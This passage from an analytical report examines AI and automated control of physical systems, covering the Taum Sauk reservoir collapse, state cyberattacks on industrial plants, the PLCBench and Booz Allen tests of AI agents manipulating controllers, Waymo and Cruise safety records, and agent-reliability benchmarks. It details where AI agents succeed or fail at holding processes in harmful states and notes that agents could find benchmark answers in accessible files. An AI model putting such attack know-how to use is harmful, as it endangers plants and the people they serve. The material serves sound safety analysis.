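A controller that could detect a wrong reading would have had plenty of evidence, but one that was only better at pumping to a given reading would not have helped. With both pumps running, the level normally rose a foot every six to eight minutes. On 11 December the reading rose only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes, when it should have risen nearly three feet. After the sudden drop on the night of 13 December, the reading took 20 minutes to reach a little over a foot above where it had been. The PLC recorded how fast the level was changing, but nobody had programmed an alarm for implausible rates. FERC thought such an alarm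 might have led an operator to investigate.

Ameren could also check the level reading against the volume of water pumped, which it could estimate from the pumps' power use or from the fall in the lower reservoir. For the week before the collapse, the two estimates differed by 18 to 114 acre-feet a day. That is equivalent to 0.3 to 2 feet of water near the top of the upper reservoir, where each foot holds 55 acre-feet. The estimates were too imprecise for filling the reservoir to within a foot of the top, but precise enough to reveal a four-foot error.

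The clearest evidence came from a pressure gauge in the powerhouse at the bottom of the mountain. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, almost a day before the collapse, it showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's own sensors. The gauge was less accurate than those sensors, unreliable while the pumps ran, and prone to drift in warm weather. But a capable controller, or an engineer who knew the plant, would have known that the gauge and sensors normally agreed in winter when the water was still.

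Using this evidence would have taken very little competence. A rule that stopped the pumps whenever the level appeared to fall while both were running would have shut them off at 11:20 p.m., nearly six hours before the collapse. Either the reservoir was losing water fast or the sensor was wrong, and stopping was right in both cases. It would have lost at most a night's pumping, since a reservoir is safe when nobody is filling it.

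A more capable system might have combined all the measurements, estimated the true level and kept pumping. That would have been useful, but it might also have given Ameren a reason to postpone the repair further or keep the margin at one foot. If the system had only issued warnings, they would have gone to people who had known about the loose pipe for ten weeks and had decided to wait until spring to fix it. A system with the authority to refuse to pump would have prevented the collapse, as long as nobody took that authority away. But the readings had been erratic during pumping since August, so it would have refused often, and staff had already weakened the probes because of false shutdowns.

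## Deliberate attacks on industrial plants: how much skill damage required

The damage to the reservoir at Taum Sauk and the pipeline at Bellingham was accidental. When people have attacked plants deliberately, the difficulty has depended on their goal. Interrupting a supply for a few hours has often taken little effort, but breaking specific machines, or holding a process in a specific dangerous state, has taken months or years of preparation and has usually failed. This only partly fits the asymmetry claim that damaging a system takes fewer abilities than running it, which implies that deliberate damage should be easy.

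### Five attacks through control systems

Governments or security researchers have attributed each of the attacks below to a state. The intruders acted on the equipment only through the plants' computers.

| Attack | Known preparation | Probable aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Several years | Slow uranium enrichment by damaging centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, by one estimate |
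| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | Cut off power and delay its return | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Months, with software written for the purpose | Cut off power and probably damage equipment | About a fifth of Kyiv's night-time demand lost for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | About a year inside the company's network | Probably physical damage to a petrochemical plant | Two emergency shutdowns |
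| Polish energy companies, December 2025 | Months inside the largest target's network | Destroy data and disable equipment | More than 30 wind and solar sites lost remote contact, but power and heat supplies continued |

Outsiders know little about how many people worked on most of these attacks. The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers. US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both Ukrainian blackouts. They also charged one employee of a Russian state research institute over Triton. The numbers of people charged are minimums, because prosecutors can charge only people they have identified.

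Only Stuxnet did lasting damage to the machines at the centre of the process. It spread to about 100,000 computers, but the only known physical damage was at the plant its makers had studied. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, and analysts still disagree about how much time Iran lost.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid caused the intended blackout, but staff went to the substations and restored power by hand. The 2016 attackers had better tools but achieved less. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also meant to damage equipment when operators restored power, and that this failed because of the attackers' mistakes.

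In the Triton case, the intruders interfered with the plant's safety system, which shuts the process down in an emergency. The investigators thought the intruders were working towards physical damage when they accidentally triggered the shutdowns, which put the plant in its safe state. In Poland, the wind and solar sites kept generating power because they did not need the remote connection.

Attackers who want a particular physical effect are in much the same position as the operator of the 1,000-step start-up. They have to get a long series of steps right in a plant they do not know well, and a plant with working protections tends to shut down when they make a mistake. Attackers who are content with any interruption can stop much earlier, and a mistake that shuts the plant down may be enough for them.

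Five cases cannot establish a failure rate. States may have carried out attacks that nobody has discovered, including some that the owners mistook for accidents, and they may have chosen to do less damage than they could have. Practice also seems to make preparation faster. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, Sandworm, the Russian military unit that investigators blame for both earlier blackouts, spent months studying the control systems of Ukrainian substations before another attack in October 2022. The security company Mandiant thought the group might have developed the industrial part of that attack in as little as two months.

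### Sabotage of the German grid

Physical sabotage can interrupt a supply with far less preparation. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) describes a series of attacks on the German grid that began in early September 2026. At first, security officials could not rule out a foreign power. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, then said investigators suspected a single climate activist, and police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September. A court has yet to decide whether he was responsible, but if the police are right, one person carried out attacks that officials had thought might be the work of a state.

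One of the attacks took five power plant units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts offline on the evening of 1 September, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026). No consumers lost power, because the German grid had other power plants and lines to fall back on. Grid operators keep such reserves mainly for equipment failures and storm damage, but here they also protected against sabotage. The 2016 attack in Kyiv blacked out part of the city even though it interrupted only about 0.2 gigawatts.

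Simple sabotage is not always so harmless. Wehrmann (2026) notes in *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* that the September attacks followed a blackout of several days. That blackout began in January 2026, when an arson attack in Berlin cut off about 45,000 households. An average outage of two days, which is probably an underestimate, would amount to 2.2 million household-hours. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outage (225,000 customers for six hours), after a state had prepared for at least half a year. By this measure arson was more effective, although a winter blackout during a war also serves other purposes.

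This kind of attack seems to have limits. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), Martin Braun, an energy expert at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, said that attackers could cause long outages in individual regions, but that a long nationwide blackout would be far more difficult. Saboteurs also have to travel to each site and risk arrest every time. An intruder who can reach many plants through a network avoids both problems, which is one reason to ask how much of the intruder's work an AI system can now do.

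### PLCBench: from network access to a lasting effect

Researchers at two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol tested one part of that work in *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026). They measured how often AI agents that could already reach a controller over a network put a process into a harmful state and kept it there.

The researchers connected real PLCs from four manufacturers to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a tank with both level and temperature, and a set of four connected tanks. They told the agent where the controller was on the network, what the process did and which harmful state to produce. The agent could see some readings from the process, but it had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of the stored values mattered. It was limited to 100 actions and one hour. Five AI models each tried all 16 pairings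 of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

A run succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 continuous seconds. A program checked this from independent recordings, not from the agent's own account. The researchers had also left every pairing alone for an hour to make sure that the harmful state did not arise by itself, and had run a prepared script to make sure that it could be reached.

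| Furthest stage reached, or passed | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 | 59% |
| Changed a stored value | 141 | 59% |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 | 57% |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

The agents failed mostly at two stages. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading, and in another 62 they changed a value linked to the process but did not sustain the effect. Agents that could read from a controller could nearly always change something too, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

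Of the 98 early failures, 96 occurred on two of the four controllers. These two had unfamiliar interfaces that stopped most models, but GPT 5.5, the strongest model tested, still succeeded in 15 of its 24 runs on them. In a separate test with one common interface, the models changed a value linked to the process in all 60 runs, and half of the runs succeeded. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard an obscure interface as a delay for attackers rather than a lasting defence.

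The later failures had more to do with the process. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks, where the agent had to keep one tank too full and hold another within a narrow range. The controller kept adjusting the process, so a single wrong value often had no lasting effect.

When the researchers repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings of the process, the agents' success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. The agents reached the controllers no more often than before, so the improvement seems to have come from understanding the process better. Operators need the same detailed readings to run a plant safely. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the readings available but separating permission to see them from permission to change anything.

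### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The average success rate was 31%, but the models differed widely. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. Even GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of the 16 pairings.

This unreliability matters less to an attacker than to an owner. Each of the 80 combinations of model, controller and process had three attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 38 combinations (48%), but all three succeeded in only 12 (15%). An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while an owner choosing a system to run the same process would want one that worked every time. The same kind of record could therefore make an owner worry about an attack and also reject the system as an operator. This is perhaps the clearest support for the asymmetry claim in the data, although it comes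 from the number of successes each side needs, not from any difference in the abilities required.

Repeated attempts also helped less than the average suggests. If each attempt had an independent 31% chance of success, about 68% of the combinations would have had a success within three tries. Only 48% did, because the successes clustered in the combinations that suited a model. An attacker with a weak model might gain more from changing models than from trying again. In a working plant, each failed attempt would also give the staff another chance to notice, as in Lohn's calculations, but nobody was watching these processes or trying to correct them.

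The researchers left out several other obstacles. The agents started with access to the controller's network, which the intruders in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia had to obtain first. The processes were simulated, and a tank that is too full for half a minute has not necessarily overflowed, let alone burst. The protective logic ran in the controller that the agents could change, and it guarded mainly against conditions more extreme than those the agents were trying to produce. A separate protection layer that covered the conditions the agents were aiming for and failed once in 100 demands would cut the success rate from 31% to about 0.3%, as long as the agents could not reach that layer too.

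Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers used to need detailed knowledge of the target in advance, and that capable agents can now recover part of it during the attack. Their results support this for small processes. But the agents received a description of the process and a goal that the researchers knew was achievable. Stuxnet's makers had to find out how a secret plant worked and what would damage it.

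### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

Two months later, the American consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen reported much more dramatic results. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in the firm's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios. They started from a compromised computer at the edge of a network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives a different account, in which the models also manipulated equipment within those 16 minutes.

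The two tests cover different parts of an attack. PLCBench starts at the controller and tests whether an agent can hold a simulated process in a particular state. Booz Allen's models had to reach the control network first, and they moved real equipment. In PLCBench, 57% of runs changed a value linked to the process. Moving a piece of equipment is closer to that than to sustaining a chosen effect.

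"Every objective in eight scenarios" is also a different kind of figure from 75 runs out of 240. If a scenario counts as a success once any model has completed it, PLCBench has a perfect score too, because at least one run succeeded in each of the 16 pairings. A success rate per attempt would be a better measure of how much an attacker could rely on the models.

Better software around the models may explain some of the difference. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the firm had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but adding cheap software then closed the gap between the models. In PLCBench, every model used the same basic tools, so the figures may be too low for an attacker who prepares the tools well. The figures are also becoming outdated, because OpenAI has since released Astra, which Machine's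 *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes as having stronger security capabilities than its predecessors.

Booz Allen advertises security monitoring for industrial systems and a laboratory in Virginia on its page *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*. A firm that does such work has the equipment and staff to test these attacks properly. It also gains customers if industrial companies are worried. This doesn't make its results wrong, but its choice of scenarios and of what counts as an objective deserves more scrutiny than usual.

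AI can also help human attackers without carrying out the whole attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. Such help could be more useful than an autonomous agent to a group that already has access to a plant but has no engineer who understands it.

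The evidence supports a narrow version of the asymmetry claim. Crude disruption has long been easy. To cause a lasting physical effect of their choice, attackers have needed to know the process, often as well as its operators do. AI is making that knowledge easier to obtain, but how much easier is unclear because neither test measured how hard it is to attack a working plant.

### What attacks can tell us about accidents

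The need for process knowledge makes a plant harder to attack but does little to prevent accidents. Any wrong command that the protections fail to stop can start one, as at Taum Sauk, where controls with no understanding of dams caused one to fail.

PLCBench offers some indirect evidence of how often wrong commands disturb a process. Of the 137 runs in which an agent changed a value linked to the process, 115 put the process in a warning state for at least five seconds and 75 produced the full effect. Disturbing these processes was much easier than controlling them. But the agents were trying to cause harm and kept adjusting their commands until something happened. A controller that enters one wrong value by mistake and then resumes normal work would probably disturb the process less often.

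PLCBench could have measured this by making random changes, or by asking the same agents to run the processes well and counting the dangerous states that resulted. It did neither. Its 31% is the success rate of deliberate attacks, so it cannot serve as an error rate in the harm formula. It also counts only the harmful state that the agent was aiming for. An agent that emptied one tank while failing to overfill the target tank was counted as a failure, even though this would be an accident at a real plant.

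A limit on which values a session may change would stop both mistaken and malicious commands, and so would a separate safety system that neither an intruder nor the plant's own AI could alter. Removing a controller from the network keeps intruders out, but it does nothing about a stuck sensor and may delay the people who would otherwise have noticed the fault remotely.

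## Driverless cars: low error rates across a large fleet

Driverless cars are the best-measured AI systems that control physical machines. The pipeline and reservoir records list accidents but not the hours of normal operation between them. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes both its crashes and its mileage, so anyone can separate its error rate from the distance its cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

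Under a federal order, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They don't have to report miles driven, and Waymo's competitors don't publish them in a comparable form. The good crash figures therefore describe only Waymo and may not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise crashed much more often. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less at the time.

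A crash rate is also an imperfect measure of error rate. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, so the rate includes other drivers' mistakes. It leaves out mistakes by Waymo cars that did not end in a crash.

### Crashes per mile

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
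| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events, with the human rate treated as exact. Treating it as exact is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes.

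The human rates come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate in the injury row, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

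Waymo sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reductions in injury crashes are for those between vehicles at intersections (15, where human drivers would have had 404), single-vehicle crashes (2 instead of 72) and crashes with pedestrians (7 instead of 93). The smallest reduction is for rear-end crashes (88 instead of 169), which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include some in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

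Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers use the same method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of the first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The injury reduction has stayed at about 80% as the mileage has grown.

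### How much the comparison depends on the human benchmark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash rate. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75%. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, a reduction very close to Waymo's own figure.

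The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The gap is partly because many police-reportable crashes injure nobody, but the choice of human benchmark matters too. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

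Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The age of the cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

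Some of Waymo's cars are also empty, so there are fewer people to injure. But a Waymo car's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off the airbags fell by 95%. The comparison leaves out snow, because these cities get very little, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day.

NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and the company's totals imply between 3.5 and 4 million a week in the first half of 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about two and a half a week, nearly twice as many as before at the same rate. Human drivers would have had about 14 over the same distance. Whether the growth reduces harm therefore depends on how many of the miles replace human driving. On Waymo's own figures, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before they caused a net increase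 in crashes. That is a larger margin than Waymo claims when it argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80%. Trips that replace walking or a train ride add new exposure, because they do not replace human driving.

### Miles needed for a claim about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test whether its cars reduce deaths. The rule of three, by which n trials without an event show a rate below about 3/n, gives an idea of how many it needs. Suppose human-driven cars are in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number of about the same size as the US average. Then

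miles without a fatal crash = 3 ÷ (1/100,000,000) = 300 million

Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Showing that its rate is at most half the human rate would take 600 million miles without a fatal crash, and showing an 80% reduction, like the one for injuries, would take 1.5 billion. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than six years to reach 1.5 billion miles. One fatal crash in that time, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 2.35 billion. Waymo does not publish how many of its roughly three serious crashes were fatal.

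Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the simulation cannot show whether they would also cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

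On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Carsifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* describes Exponent's findings. After the impact, the car failed to locate the woman because most of her body was below the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software also misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, and it did so at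 up to 12.4 km/h. If it had classified the collision correctly, it could have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is normally a safe state for a damaged car, since it avoids a second crash. But with a person underneath, the only safe state was standing still. Pulling over is also more complicated than standing still, so a simpler car that always stopped and stayed still after a collision would have done less harm here, though it might do more on a fast road, where other cars could run into it.

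Exponent thought the Cruise car could not have predicted the collision, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Its programming could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her afterwards although her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. The paper also argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring a remote worker's confirmation before a car moved after such a crash. Once the car was moving, a remote worker would not have had time to step in, because a car at 12.4 km/h covers six metres in about two seconds.

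Cruise recalled the software, which NHTSA said was running on 950 vehicles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it alleged, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but that Cruise's crisis team had to discover it for itself early the next morning.

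### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in uncertain cases a car may first send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go.

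Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the confirmation requests came in a burst and formed a backlog. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. If each car sends one request an hour, the workers can keep up. If each sends three, the workers receive 2,487 requests an hour and fall behind by nearly 1,300. A car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits more than an hour for an answer. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

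The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. Staff had to retrieve the rest by hand, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records at least 63 such retrievals. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews, including some on their way to the substation fire. The city's emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold.

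Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of blocked streets between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already on the road. The cars also got in each other's way, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some cars in such a jam have to move before others can, so it may be hard to clear if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately.

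Hardly any of this appears in Waymo's crash rates, which count only collisions. Afterwards the company began updating its software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with dark signals while making fewer requests. This leaves more of the decision at those junctions to each car's software. The company also trained more hotline staff and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

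Cars still became stranded together for other reasons after the updates. Following the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

An average rate gives little warning of days when many cars stall at once, just as it gives little warning of one faulty update disabling thirty water tanks. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,488 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, four or five stall on an average day, and very rarely more than a dozen. If a common cause instead stalls the entire fleet on one day in 1,000, the average is the same.

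### School buses: one release on 3,067 cars

In American cities, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses but then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, so some cars calculated that they were in a school bus's way and drove on to clear it. Like Knight Capital's old trading code, the feature had done no harm until somebody changed another part of the program.

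All 3,067 cars in the recall had the faulty software, so any of them could make the same error when it met a school bus in similar circumstances, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger on one route. Between 25 September and 14 November, the fault led to 12 known traffic citations and no collisions. At two million miles a week, this is less than one citation per million miles. The rate per stopped school bus would be much higher, and is a better measure of this error because most miles involve no school bus.

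Companies can look for such faults by installing a new release on part of the fleet first. If 5% of the cars received the release, they would drive about 100,000 miles a week. At the rate of these citations, they would need to drive about 3.6 million miles, which would take 36 weeks, to have a 95% chance of receiving even one. The whole fleet drove that far in under two weeks. Monitoring the cars' behaviour directly should find problems sooner than waiting for police citations, and Waymo identified its first known case, on 22 September, without one.

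Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and no authority could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days. The correction made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way.

The update did not end the violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the update was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, but the rate may still have fallen, because the later incidents occurred over a longer period and many more miles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received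 no citations since March.

In at least one later incident, the error came instead from a human check meant to prevent errors. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Correcting the car's priorities could not prevent this error unless the software also stopped workers from overruling what the car's sensors detected.

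### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars also repeated an error on freeways. In spring 2026, several drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and updated the software. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return within days.

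In November, after more cars had entered construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so a regulator that waited for the injury rate to rise would have had no reason to act. The published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it could not have helped either.

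Waymo issued two recalls on the same day that month, covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November. It was still working on the one for closed lanes two weeks later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

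## AI agents: what happens to errors as capability rises

Few companies, if any, publish figures for AI agents like those Waymo publishes on its crashes and mileage. Agents' errors are therefore easiest to study in tests, where researchers can give an agent the same task several times and count its failures. Researchers can also test older and weaker models to check whether errors become rarer as competence rises.

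### Fifteen models and five attempts at every task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, opening files and running code. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline and can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. The agents had looked more overconfident on the full set, since a faulty key can make a confident, correct answer count as wrong.

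Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed details such as date formats, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time. After finishing each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

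Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the others, and 0.04 if two do. In the paper's example, an agent approves a refund request three times out of five and denies it twice. Its success rate is 0.6, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, and two customers with identical tickets may get different answers.

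### Accuracy rose more than reliability

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability and the most accurate 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues found that, over the two years the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

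The gap is probably smaller than these scores make it look, because even a poor agent has a high reliability score. Reliability did improve, though less than accuracy. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the distance from a perfect reliability score falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

The least accurate agent also has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80, apparently because it fails most tasks every time. The lowest, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%. This pattern is partly a matter of arithmetic. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so for an agent with average accuracy a,

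outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.44 at 16.7%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly so. That makes it harder to interpret their finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and therefore varies more between attempts. That may well be right, but some small models may be consistent simply because they keep failing.

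An agent with very high accuracy must also be consistent. By the formula, 99% accuracy requires an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that sufficiently capable models would be reliable, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs to be measured separately. For some jobs, even 99% would be far too low. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 1,000-step plant start-up without an error about once in 23,000 attempts.

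Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every attempt but in a different order. The order hardly matters when an agent looks up two web pages, but it does matter when the agent must open a valve before starting a pump.

Most models coped well when their tools failed. They were more sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA, where some lost a good deal of accuracy on reworded questions. The injected tool faults were mostly obvious, such as error messages and tools that did not respond. Retrying after an error message does not show that an agent would notice plausible but wrong readings, like those the pressure sensors at Taum Sauk kept sending.

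As of November 2026, the tracker covers none of the models that now lead the field. Princeton University reports that the earlier trend continued in the newest models it does include: accuracy jumped, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers corrected their first consistency formula after four readers pointed out that it gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Agents could also find some of GAIA's answers in a file they could access or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final version of the study closes these loopholes.

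### Whether agents can tell when they will fail

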